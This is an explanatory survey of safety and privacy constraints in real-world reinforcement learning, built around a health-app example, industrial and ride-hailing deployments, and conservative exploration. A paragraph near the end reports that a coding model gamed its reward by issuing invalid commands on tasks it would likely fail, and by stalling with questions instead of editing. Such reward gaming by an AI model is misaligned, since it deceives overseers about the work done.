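# Safety and privacy constraints in real-world reinforcement learning

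## Reinforcement learning and what games and simulators allow it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The program acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score, without being shown the correct action. The method has reached superhuman play in games, and it now trains robots to walk and dance. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) attributes such successes to lengthy interaction with the environment or an accurate simulator of it, and to the environment changing little afterwards. Health care and education often offer neither condition. A failed trial there can also hurt somebody, and every trial leaves a record about a person.

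### The loop, with a health app as the example

A simple app that sends patients with diabetes a daily prompt to walk more is enough to define the terms of reinforcement learning. More complex systems of this kind already exist. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) describes a 24-week trial in which an algorithm chose daily text messages for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports a 60-day trial with 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers. *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) describes applying the method to daily texts about diabetes medication.

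Each morning the app reads the patient's *state*: how much the patient has walked lately (in five bands), whether it is a weekday or a weekend, and whether it sent a prompt yesterday. The number of states is S = 5 × 2 × 2 = 20. The app then takes one of A = 5 *actions*, sending one of four kinds of prompt or none. A day later it receives a *reward*, the patient's step count over those 24 hours, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. By then the patient is in a new state, partly because of the prompt, and the loop starts again. Each patient's 60 days form an *episode* of length H = 60, and K is the number of patients.

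A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* V(s) is the expected total reward over the whole course for a patient who starts in state s. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the app takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Q matters because prompts have delayed effects. A nagging message might gain 500 steps today but lead the patient to ignore the app for a fortnight, and Q includes that later effect as well as today's gain.

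This setup becomes a *Markov decision process* if we assume that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. That assumption is false for the app as described, because a patient who has had forty prompts will probably not respond like one who has had two. The designer can add the number of prompts so far to the state, but that increases the number of states from 20 to as many as 1,200. Gazi and colleagues note that a designer can always restore the assumption by treating the patient's entire history as the state, though the state space may then be too large to use.

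### Regret, exploration and optimism

Learning has a cost, and *regret* measures it. For each patient k, take the value V* of the best policy from that patient's starting state sₖ, subtract the value Vₖ of the policy the app actually followed, and add up the differences:

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ V*(sₖ) − Vₖ(sₖ) ], for k = 1, …, K.

If an app never learns and each patient scores 6 points below the possible 60, its regret reaches 6,000 after a thousand patients and keeps growing at the same rate. Regret grows more slowly over time if the app learns. Theorists count an algorithm as successful when regret divided by the number of patients, K, tends to zero. Gazi and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate regret in a real deployment because V*, the best achievable expected score, is unknown.

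To bend the line, the app has to explore, which means taking actions with uncertain results to learn about them. Suppose it tries the message about social support on three rainy days and sees few steps. If it always picks the message with the best average so far, it may never send that one again, even if it is the best of the five. The simplest remedy is to choose at random on a fixed share of days, and Lee and colleagues used a version of this. Random choice works well when each day's result is independent of the other days, but badly when the benefit depends on a sequence of actions. If only ten particular prompts in a row produce the benefit, choosing uniformly among five actions will produce that sequence about once in 9.8 million attempts. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) warn in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of undirected exploration can take exponentially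 long.

Most algorithms with proven guarantees rely instead on *optimism*, which means acting as if each uncertain option were as good as the data allow. The learner computes a *confidence interval* for each option's value, a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability such as 95%. It then acts as if the value were at the upper end of that range. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as much data halves it.

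Before each new patient, UCBVI, the algorithm of Azar and colleagues, counts how often it has taken each action in each state, N(s, a), and estimates from those counts how likely each next state is. It then works backwards from the last day of the course to the first. For each state and action, it adds up the reward, the estimated value of what follows, and a bonus proportional to H/√N(s, a), and caps the sum at H, the largest total any patient could reach. An action the app has never taken in a state gets the full H. The app then sends the prompt with the highest sum. A good prompt benefits the patient, while a poor one produces an observation that shrinks the bonus and lowers the sum, so the algorithm does not repeat the mistake indefinitely.

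The proof requires large bonuses. With 1,000 patients and a 95% guarantee, the simpler of the two published formulas gives a bonus above the cap until the app has taken the same action in the same state about 20,000 times. A thousand patients supply 60,000 patient-days, or 600 for each of the 100 state-action pairs if spread evenly. So for most of such a trial, all five prompts would tie at the maximum and the choice among them would be arbitrary.

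Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, established how well any algorithm can do in the worst case when S and A are small. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable regret is

min { √(S·A·H³·K), H·K }.

The second term is trivial, since the loss on each of the K patients cannot exceed H points. The first term grows with the square root of K, so with four times as many patients, the total regret only doubles and the average loss per patient halves. This rate allows patients' responses to change over the 60 days, as they do when people tire of prompts. If responses did not change, H³ would fall to H² once K is very large, as Azar and colleagues showed.

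With the app's numbers, the first term drops below the trivial one only after S·A·H = 6,000 patients. Reducing the average loss to a tenth of the maximum takes on the order of 600,000 patients. These are worst-case figures, and Gazi and colleagues consider such bounds too pessimistic for many applications. The bound also limits only the total loss, so it doesn't protect the patients who enrol first. Gazi and colleagues observe that algorithms with good regret guarantees can still perform very poorly early on, when data are scarce.

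This arithmetic helps explain why the trials by Aguilera and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues both treated each day as a separate problem with H = 1, known as a contextual bandit. Under the same formula, coming within a tenth of the best then takes about 10,000 patient-days, or some 170 patients for 60 days each, though this gives fewer effective observations because one patient's days resemble each other. However, the objective no longer includes the fortnight of ignored messages. The designers of HeartSteps, a walking app that Gazi and colleagues use as their case study, partly accounted for such delayed effects by estimating long-run effects from an earlier trial and adding the estimate to each day's reward.

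### What a game or a simulator grants

A simulator makes each trial easier and safer to run, but it does not reduce the number of trials needed. According to Zhang and colleagues, even a learner that can jump to any state and test any action there needs data of the same order of magnitude as one that cannot. The usual algorithms rely on easy, safe trials in at least five ways.

Of the things games and simulators allow, only resets are built into the mathematics, since the regret formula is a sum over K fresh starts. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) notes that typical implementations return to a starting state thousands or millions of times, usually every 100 to 1,000 steps. When resets were made rare in a set of simulated robot tasks, both standard algorithms and those designed to work without resets struggled and often got stuck in one part of the environment.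 A robot arm, for example, can push an object out of its own reach and have no way to get it back. In the health app, the algorithm gets a fresh start with each new patient, but it cannot reset a patient whose treatment went badly.

Failures in a game or simulator also do no real damage and can be repeated without limit. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained humanoid robots to walk on a single graphics card by running thousands of simulated copies at once. An episode ended when any part of the robot other than its feet touched the ground, and in the hardest setting the simulator shoved each copy every one to three seconds. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) estimates that tens of millions of interactions on a physical robot would take months of operation, with mechanical wear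 and constant human supervision. Training on hardware is slow even when nothing breaks. On the physical test platform in *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), 10 million training steps take about 19 days.

Optimism about untried actions depends on being able to fail without lasting harm. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) argue that most regret guarantees "essentially rely on trying all possible behaviors". In their example, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever. The learner can't tell which is which until it tries one, and optimism gives both the same top score. Scaling rewards to a fixed range hides this problem. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) notes that in bandit problems, bounded rewards are enough to make every error recoverable. If a patient collapses on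 a walk that the app suggested, the app records a loss of at most 60 points, which extra steps from other patients can make up.

A game also comes with a score, and a simulator gives exact access to every quantity a designer might want to reward. Seo and colleagues wrote a reward with fewer than ten terms, including walking speed, foot height, an upright torso and a bonus for not having fallen, and the simulator supplied each of them without error at every time step. Algorithms that maximise a single number after every action need that number to be available and complete. Step counts are often missing in practice, and participants in the trial by Aguilera and colleagues lacked an average of 20 days of step data because of transmission errors. Step counts are also incomplete because they don't measure blisters, irritation or blood sugar.

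The rules of a game stay the same, so UCBVI can pool every observation since the first episode, and developers can train a policy once and then freeze it, as the makers of a champion-beating driver for the racing simulator Gran Turismo did. A real robot will differ from the simulated one, so designers vary friction, mass and delays during training. Changes are harder to anticipate with patients. The four deployments of HeartSteps moved from sedentary adults to people with high blood pressure and later to people with obesity, and the developers could not assume that old data described the new users. Patients' responses may also change within a single course of treatment. Lee and colleagues found that their algorithm added 296 daily steps relative to no prompts in the first month and 210 in the second. The drop is within the noise, though it would fit with users growing used to the messages.

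Finally, a simulator holds no one's personal data, so an algorithm can store every transition indefinitely and base its next action on exact counts. In the app, those counts are medical records. Aguilera and colleagues fed depression scores, age and gender into their algorithm, and Lee and colleagues retrained theirs every week on the pooled history of its users. If only one earlier patient was in a rare state, the prompt sent to the next patient in that state may reveal how the first one responded. Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning*, cite personalised health care as a reason to put privacy limits on exploration itself, and their algorithm adds noise to the counts it uses.

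### The changed problem

Without these allowances the objective needs conditions. In place of "maximise expected total reward", the problem reads:

maximise E[R₁ + … + R_H] subject to π ∈ Π, (π₁, …, π_K) ∈ Λ, M ∈ Ψ.

Here π is the policy that the learner delivers at the end, and Π is the set of acceptable policies. The policies π₁ to π_K are the ones that real patients receive during learning, and Λ is the set of acceptable ways to learn. M is the procedure that turns patients' data into prompts and published results, and Ψ is the set of procedures that reveal little enough about any one person. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines its field by performance and safety "during the learning and/or deployment processes", which corresponds to Λ and Π, while privacy needs the third condition, that M belongs to Ψ.

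A system can easily satisfy Π, the condition on the policy, while violating Λ, the condition on learning. An app does this if it sends hundreds of people harmful prompts before arriving at a harmless policy. Several requirements therefore have a weaker form, which applies only to the final policy, and a stronger form, which also protects the people treated during learning.

| Requirement | What it restricts | In the health app |
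|---|---|---|
| Do no worse than the existing system | The learning process | Patients walk at least about as much, throughout, as under the clinic's fixed message schedule |
| Limit expected cost | The policy; in the stronger form, the learning process too | Patients receive no more than 20 prompts each on average |
| Avoid dangerous states | The policy and the learning process, at every step | No prompt to exercise goes out while blood sugar is low |
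| Test a policy before it acts | The learning process | A new policy reaches patients only after records from an earlier policy support it |
| Protect people's data | What the data reveal | The prompts that others receive disclose little about any one patient |

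## How far reinforcement learning is used in real systems, and why not further

Researchers who work on safety and privacy constraints often present them as the reason reinforcement learning has spread so slowly outside games and simulators. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) described real-world uptake as much slower than progress in simulation. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) called use in real systems "still rare" and named the lack of guarantees during learning as a major obstacle. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) reported that the method was still struggling to gain traction in many applications. These remarks are weak evidence because none of the papers counts deployments and the remarks come from introductions, where authors explain why their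 own work matters. Whether they hold also depends on what counts as use.

Developers can train a policy in a simulator, then freeze it and deploy it without further learning. They can also collect data from a deployed policy and retrain it at intervals, or let the policy keep learning while it acts, so that this hour's results change the next hour's decisions. The shorter the retraining interval, the closer retraining comes to continuous learning. A frozen policy has done all its exploring in the simulator, where mistakes do no harm, while a policy that learns in service makes its mistakes on customers, patients or equipment.

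### Frozen policies

The claim of limited adoption is partly out of date if frozen policies, which stop learning before they are deployed, count as use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and trace it from a backgammon program of the 1990s to policies that controlled stratospheric balloons (2020) and experimental fusion reactors called tokamaks (2022). In their view, these environments were stable or easy to simulate, or the deployment was too short or too local for much to change.

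Walking robots fit the same pattern. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (Ter, Adetifa and Udekwe, 2025) lists gaits that were learned in simulation and work on physical robots such as ANYmal and Cassie. The readiness scale it describes runs from 0 for simulation only to 5 for a commercial product, and a laboratory demonstration reaches only 1 or 2.

Commercial coding assistants also learn mainly in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training of Composer, a coding model from the software company Cursor. It explains that simulation works well for coding because a computer is much easier to simulate faithfully than the world a robot moves in, although the person giving the instructions is hard to simulate.

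Industrial plants are harder to simulate, as a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt illustrates. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a policy that decides every three minutes how to run the network's two combined heat and power units, gas boiler and heat store. Its developers trained it in a detailed simulation that they had calibrated against measurements from the plant. In a two-day check, the simulated totals were within 6% of the measured totals for electricity and 5% for gas. The developers then ran the policy on the real network for three days and compared it with the plant's rule-based controller.

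| Measure | Simulation, 90 days: rules | Simulation, 90 days: learned | Real network, 3 days: rules | Real network, 3 days: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean run time of the heat and power units (hours; longer means less wear) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
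| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned policy cut operating costs by 18%. On the real network, it cost 4% more than the rules, and the temperature shortfall was three times as large. The test lasted only three days and the runs started at different temperatures, so the cost difference could easily be noise. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that the simulator was calibrated against the wrong measure, since a simulator can be nearly right about two-day energy totals and still be wrong about the water temperature at a given moment.

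The policy also had a weakness unrelated to the move to real equipment. In both settings it kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging, left one of the two heat and power units off, and made no use of changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues attributed this to missing forecasts, the weights in the reward, and a discount factor that undervalued later savings. The learned policy performed worse than the old controller it was meant to replace, but the plant was never in much danger because the old controller took over whenever the temperature left its permitted range.

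The best-known claims of real-world use are for cooling, but the public evidence is limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts one case, a pair of live experiments in commercial buildings with the equipment maker Trane Technologies. The policy chose twelve settings at a time for the existing controllers to follow, and handed control back when it had no safe action. The survey does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that a learned policy ran it. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise concludes that deployment evidence "has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication".

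### Policies that keep learning

Lyft, a ride-hailing company, put a policy that learns in real time at the centre of its business. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how it assigns drivers to riders. For each place and time, the algorithm keeps an estimate V of what an average driver there will earn over the next few hours. It scores a possible match by how much the trip would add to the driver's long-run earnings:

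score = r + (1 − p)·(γᵈ·V(s′) − V(s)).

Here r is the expected fare, p is the chance of a cancellation, s and s′ are the driver's situations before and after the trip, d is the trip's duration, and γ is a factor below 1 that discounts later earnings. Without cancellations or discounting, a $45 trip from an area where V is $225 to a quiet suburb where V is $170 scores 45 + 170 − 225 = −10. A $30 trip from the same area to a busy district where V is $230 scores 30 + 230 − 225 = 35, so the cheaper trip is the better match.

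Every few seconds, the system picks the set of matches with the highest total score. It then moves each V(s) a small step towards the fare plus the discounted value of the destination. When demand rose and drivers ran short in Miami on New Year's Eve, its estimates of V(s) there also rose. Earlier ride-hailing systems learned such values from historical data and left them unchanged for about a week at a time.

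Lyft tested the algorithm by switching it on and off for everyone in a region, a method called a *switchback* experiment. Giving it to only half of the users would not have worked, because both halves would have shared the same drivers, and better positioning for one group would have helped the other. In a simplified version of the design, each hour of the week is randomly assigned to "on" or "off", and the assignments reverse the following week. The measurements took two to three hours to settle after each switch, so a clean comparison required blocks of more than four hours, and the test had to run for weeks to collect enough of them.

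During the experiment, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the gain at more than $30 million in revenue a year, and it completed the rollout in late 2021. In the "off" hours Lyft ran its matching without the learned values at all, so the experiment measured the benefit of using them but not how much of that benefit depends on updating them every few seconds.

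Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. Cursor updates Tab's policy every couple of hours. They illustrate the reward with a simple version that gives 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the best policy shows nothing whenever p is below 25%.

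The training method makes choices that earned a high reward more likely and the others less likely. It works only on data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases each new version to users and collects their responses within 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was almost entirely that users had fewer unwanted suggestions to dismiss.

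Both companies work in conditions close to those of a simulator. Mistakes do little harm, since a poor match wastes a few minutes and a poor suggestion is only a brief distraction. Feedback also arrives quickly, and Tab handles more than 30 million requests in a two-hour cycle.

Health applications have none of this. The trials described earlier, with text messages for diabetes patients and prompts for Fitbit users, learned from participants while they ran, but each was a fixed-length experiment. Gazi and colleagues see promise in such trials but point out that a badly timed message can make someone delete the app, which ends the learning for that person. The users, phones and recorded variables may also have changed by the next deployment. They therefore treat learning during deployment as one part of a cycle, in which researchers analyse the data after each deployment and redesign the algorithm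 before the next.

Heating and cooling systems have also begun to learn while in use, on a very small scale. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) found only 43 days of earlier field tests in homes in the peer-reviewed literature, and added a month of testing in an occupied house in Indiana. The policy first learned to imitate the existing heating control from about four weeks of records, then updated itself daily. It reduced the heat pump's energy use by 20.9% compared with a constant thermostat setting (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%). Much of that saving came from keeping the house colder, at 18.3 °C on average against a preferred 19.5 °C. After adjustment for indoor temperature, the saving was 8.0%. The occupants complained of discomfort three times.

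*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, late 2026) describes a hotel cooling controller that retrains itself at two o'clock each night on a small computer in the building. It calculates valve settings for 104 units, but so far it has run only in *shadow mode*, which means that the system logs the settings without applying them. After replaying 60 days of data, Ali and colleagues judged the controller fit to take over, but they write that only a live pilot can establish whether it would do better than the existing one.

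### Does unsafe exploration explain the gap?

One argument is that safety constraints hold back adoption because operators need a guarantee that performance won't fall far below what they already have, and standard algorithms don't provide one. A system that learns in service has to explore, and nothing limits the early losses this brings. Garcelon and colleagues argue along these lines, and *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) adds that designers want the better policy but are wary of the losses incurred while learning it.

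The deployments show that a system can learn without deliberate exploration, but that it may learn something false. Lyft's learning loop makes no deliberately random matches, because riders appearing in unpredictable places supply much of the variety. The Indiana controller did not explore either, and its estimate of the effect of sunlight drifted below zero, which would mean that sunshine cools the house. Mulayim and colleagues suspect that a lack of informative data contributed. Ali and colleagues met a similar problem when they built their first simulator from hotel records. The existing controller opens the valve when a room is hot, so for some units the simulator reproduced the association between open valves and hot rooms but missed that opening a valve cools the room.

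Early losses are limited to H points per episode, but that limit offers little protection if the damage is permanent. In Indiana, the first complaint came on the second day, when the controller let the house get quite cold. The controller was using the policy it had estimated to be best, based on a poor starting estimate, and was not experimenting. A ban on exploration would not have prevented the complaint, so any guarantee has to cover bad estimates as well as deliberate trials.

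The premise about operators seems to me the one most in need of qualification, because Lyft and Cursor went ahead without a mathematical guarantee.

They relied on live experiments and on being able to switch back quickly. Where a failure would be more serious, owners ask for more assurance in advance. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that owners often decide whether to grant access to a system based on how well the first policy performs, and Ali and colleagues were not allowed to try exploratory actions in the hotel.

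The last premise is true of standard algorithms. Engineers can supply part of what these algorithms lack with separate components, as they did at the Darmstadt plant with a fallback controller. The controller kept the temperature within limits, but it did not stop the learned policy from performing worse than the rules.

The argument is therefore strongest for systems that keep learning while in use and whose mistakes have serious consequences, such as those that control a hotel's cooling or choose a patient's treatment. It cannot explain why frozen policies, which stop learning before they are deployed, are also scarce in buildings and factories, since they do not explore.

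### Other explanations

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues listed nine obstacles in 2019, and later deployments ran into all of them.

| Obstacle listed in 2019 | A later example |
|---|---|
| Learning from fixed records of another controller | The Indiana records held mostly constant thermostat settings, which made the house's thermal behaviour hard to estimate |
| Few samples from the real system | Most of the Indiana controller's parameters were still changing after a month |
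| Large, continuous sets of states and actions | The Darmstadt developers cut continuous settings down to three options for each of four devices, or 81 combinations |
| Safety constraints | In production mode, the Darmstadt buffer tank must stay between 45 and 85 °C |
| Hidden or changing conditions | Three temperature sensors per tank cannot fix exactly how much heat the Darmstadt store holds |
| Unclear or conflicting rewards | A reliable heat supply has no market price to set against the cost of gas |
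| Operators who want explanations | Lyft rejected deep neural networks as too opaque for so critical a component |
| Decisions in real time | Lyft handles thousands of requests a minute |
| Delays | Stored heat pays off only later, when energy prices change |

Only one of the nine obstacles is itself a safety constraint, although the need for safety is one reason why samples are few and developers rely on old records. Privacy is not on the list. Gazi and colleagues attribute the obstacles to the lack of two conditions that made the successes in games possible, ample interaction and a stable environment. Their reasons why interaction is scarce include the risks of harming, burdening or losing people.

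A simpler explanation is that existing methods are often good enough. Mulayim and colleagues also tested *model predictive control* in the Indiana house. This established technique uses a model of the building to plan several hours ahead and revises the plan at every step. It saved 18.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the learned policy's 20.9%, and kept the house more comfortable. They also cite a comparison in a commercial test building, where a form of predictive control saved over 50% and reinforcement learning saved 48%. Salaorni and colleagues found that learned policies outperformed rule-based ones in realistic simulators, for instance in running a dam, but the rules were crude, such as always releasing the maximum or an average amount of water. An operator who already has a well-tuned controller stands to gain less from reinforcement learning, and so has less reason to accept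 any risk.

Reinforcement learning may still require less labour than predictive control. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up a new house would take about six days of work with their learned controller and nine with predictive control. The estimate is based on one house and on controllers that doctoral students built. It also depends on doing without a simulator, because building a detailed one for every house would bring back the engineering work that learning is supposed to save. In Darmstadt, a new component or electricity tariff could require revising the simulation and retraining the policy. Frozen policies have done best in coding, games and legged locomotion, where one simulator serves many deployments, and this pattern is consistent with the effort that simulators require.

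Designing a suitable reward is another obstacle, even when a system learns from live users. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, had issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor's engineers caught the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and they changed the reward. They argue that real users expose such problems sooner than a benchmark would. That is plausible for a coding tool, where a dissatisfied user complains within the hour, but less plausible where the harm takes months to appear.

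Finally, people have to accept the system. Lademann and colleagues warn that operators may distrust a policy that departs from the rules they know, even if it performs well. At Lyft, many teams had to agree before the launch, because an algorithm that learns from its surroundings also reacts to changes that other teams make. The project ran from early 2020 to late 2021.

### Should a deployed policy keep learning?

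Behdin and colleagues conclude that freezing a policy is usually a mistake because conditions change after deployment. Their argument concerns what they call *measurable deployment*, in which the system still receives a trustworthy reward signal but lacks the capacity, time or data to find the best possible policy. They name four sources of change. The system's own actions alter its environment, as when a recommendation shifts a user's tastes. Equipment ages and markets move. The goals may change with new regulations or priorities. Situations also arise that never occurred in training. A frozen policy gets worse until somebody notices and retrains it, while a continual learner could adjust as conditions change.

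They do not argue that every system should keep learning after deployment. Further training cannot improve a program that has provably solved checkers, for example. For other systems, they suggest asking whether feedback continues after deployment, whether performance declines without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. If the answer to all three is yes, freezing the policy sacrifices performance.

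The evidence that continual learning outperforms periodic retraining is weaker than the reasoning for it. In a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, a frozen policy failed and a continual learner kept working, but Behdin and colleagues designed the environment to include that drift. Their main real-world cases are Lyft and Cursor Tab. Lyft compared using learned values with using none, and Cursor compared a new model with an older one. Neither tested continual learning against a policy retrained every week or month, so the cases show that continual learning can work at scale but not how much it adds.

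The case for freezing a policy is that engineers can test it thoroughly, catalogue its failures and know that the policy in service is the one they tested. Freezing also prevents a corrupted reward from changing the policy, whereas a learning system will adapt to false readings from a degraded sensor. Behdin and colleagues accept the point about rewards and limit their claim to rewards that can be trusted. They answer the testing argument by saying that a frozen policy in a changing world either degrades or needs human intervention, and that both carry risks. This shows that a safety test becomes outdated, but not that a policy that keeps learning is safer in the meantime.

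Some developers take a middle course and test every update before releasing it. Composer's engineers run each new version through a set of evaluations and can release one about every five hours. The hotel system scores each night's candidate on Sunday data held back from training, and it can restore the previous version by copying a file. Testing every update works only if each test takes less time than the interval between updates. Lyft's estimates change every few seconds, but its measurements take two to three hours to settle after a change, so Lyft can't test each version of the policy before it acts. It could test only the learning procedure as a whole, and a safety guarantee for such a system has to cover that procedure too.

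## Doing no worse than the system already in place

Unlike a fallback controller such as the one in Darmstadt, *conservative exploration* limits how much worse a learned policy can perform than the old rules. The designer names a baseline policy, usually the rule already in use, and requires that at every point during learning the learner has earned nearly as much reward as the baseline would have.

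For the health app, the baseline could be the clinic's fixed message schedule. Let V_b be the expected total reward per patient under that schedule, and Vⱼ the expected total under the policy the app used for patient j. The condition is

V₁ + … + Vₖ ≥ (1 − α)·k·V_b, for every k = 1, …, K.

Here α is the share of the baseline's reward that the clinic is willing to lose. If the schedule is worth 30 points per patient and α = 0.1, the policies for the first ten patients must have a combined value of at least 270, and those for the first hundred at least 2,700. The app can only estimate these values, so it guarantees that the condition holds throughout with a chosen high probability. The condition applies to the same reward that the learner maximises, unlike a limit on a separate quantity such as the number of prompts.

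### The exploration budget

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) develops the method for problems in which an action does not affect later situations. In its example, a manager wants to try new content on a company's website without losing more than 10% of revenue at any time. The learner tracks a *budget*, the reward earned so far minus the reward the condition requires.

Suppose the baseline earns μ a day and α = 0.1. On a baseline day the learner earns μ while the requirement rises by 0.9μ, so the budget grows by 0.1μ. A new action might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.9μ. The learner therefore needs nine baseline days to build up enough budget for one exploratory day. Over the ten days it earns at least 9μ, which is 90% of what the baseline would have earned.

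Conservative UCB first picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, as any optimistic learner would. It then calculates the budget that would remain after that action, valuing the proposed day and all past exploratory days at the lower end of their confidence intervals. If that budget is zero or more, it takes the action. Otherwise, it takes the baseline action. The algorithm values an untried action at zero, so exploration uses up a lot of the budget at the start. As data accumulate, the lower bounds rise, which restores some of the budget.

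A simpler approach is to run the baseline until the budget is large enough and then explore freely. Wu and colleagues calculated that this would multiply the regret by about 1/(αμ), whereas Conservative UCB only adds a fixed amount, up to logarithmic factors. *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed that this estimate was too pessimistic, because the learner needs enough budget to explore only until it overtakes the baseline, not for the whole run.

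The argument also gives the price of the condition. Write Δ for the gap between the best policy and the baseline, V* − V_b, and κ for the loss per patient that the clinic tolerates, αV_b. Suppose an ordinary learner's regret after n exploratory patients is at most ξ√n, where ξ depends on the size of the problem. The best policy exceeds the required level by Δ + κ per patient, so the learner's shortfall against the requirement is at most

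ξ√n − (Δ + κ)·n.

This rises at first and then falls, with a maximum of ξ²/(4(Δ + κ)). Each baseline patient adds κ to the budget, so ξ²/(4κ(Δ + κ)) baseline patients are enough, however many patients come later. Yang and colleagues proved that no learner can do fundamentally better in the worst case. With small S and A, any algorithm that meets the condition has a worst-case regret of at least the order of

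√(S·A·H³·K) + S·A·H³·Δ / (κ(κ + Δ)).

The first term is the ordinary cost of learning. The condition adds the second, which does not grow with the number of patients.

Even a fixed number of baseline patients can be larger than any trial. In the app, S·A·H³ is 21.6 million. If the schedule is worth 30 points and the best policy 36, then Δ = 6 and κ = 3. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the formula then gives 200,000 baseline patients, so an app that relied on this guarantee would never leave the schedule in a trial of 1,000 people. If the app instead treats each day as a separate problem, with a baseline of 0.5 points a day and a best policy of 0.6, the same formula gives about 3,300 patient-days, or 56 patients for 60 days each. The amount of baseline data the condition requires is thus another reason to ignore delayed effects, as the trials described earlier did.

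In practice, much of the caution comes from loose estimates. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020), Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues simulated a version of Conservative UCB that could check the condition against the true values, and its regret was almost the same as with no condition. They then changed the real algorithm to credit past exploration with the rewards it actually brought, minus a margin for chance. They also made it choose the most promising safe action before considering the baseline when the most promising action overall is too risky. With ten actions and α = 0.05, these changes cut regret by more than 51% even in the least favourable of 70 random problems.

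### What "no worse" means when actions have lasting effects

The budget works because a baseline day always adds to it, but Garcelon and colleagues pointed out in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that this may no longer be true once actions change the state. Suppose the clinic's schedule normally earns 0.5 points a day, so the requirement rises by 0.45 a day. The app tries a nagging message, and the patient ignores the app for a fortnight. Even the schedule earns only 0.4 a day during that time, so each baseline day reduces the budget by 0.05. An action can appear to fit within the budget on the day and still lead to a state from which the learner cannot meet the condition, even by returning to the baseline.

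The problem doesn't carry over from one patient to the next, because each patient starts afresh. The budget is then counted in patients instead of days, and treating nine patients on the schedule allows one to be treated with a policy that might achieve nothing. "No worse" is harder to define for systems that never start afresh, such as a heating network. Garcelon and colleagues considered four definitions.

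One version of the condition requires the long-run averages of the chosen policies to be no worse than the baseline's. A policy's long-run average is the average reward per step it would earn if it ran forever. But the learner runs each policy for a limited time, starting from whatever state the previous one left behind. A heating policy with an excellent average may first need a week to warm up a cold building, so a learner that keeps switching policies could meet the condition while the building stays cold.

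Comparing the rewards actually received avoids this, but a run of unlucky days could then break the condition even if the learner had used the best policy from the start. To allow for bad luck, the designer would have to permit an extra loss that grows with the square root of time, an allowance that Garcelon and colleagues considered too loose.

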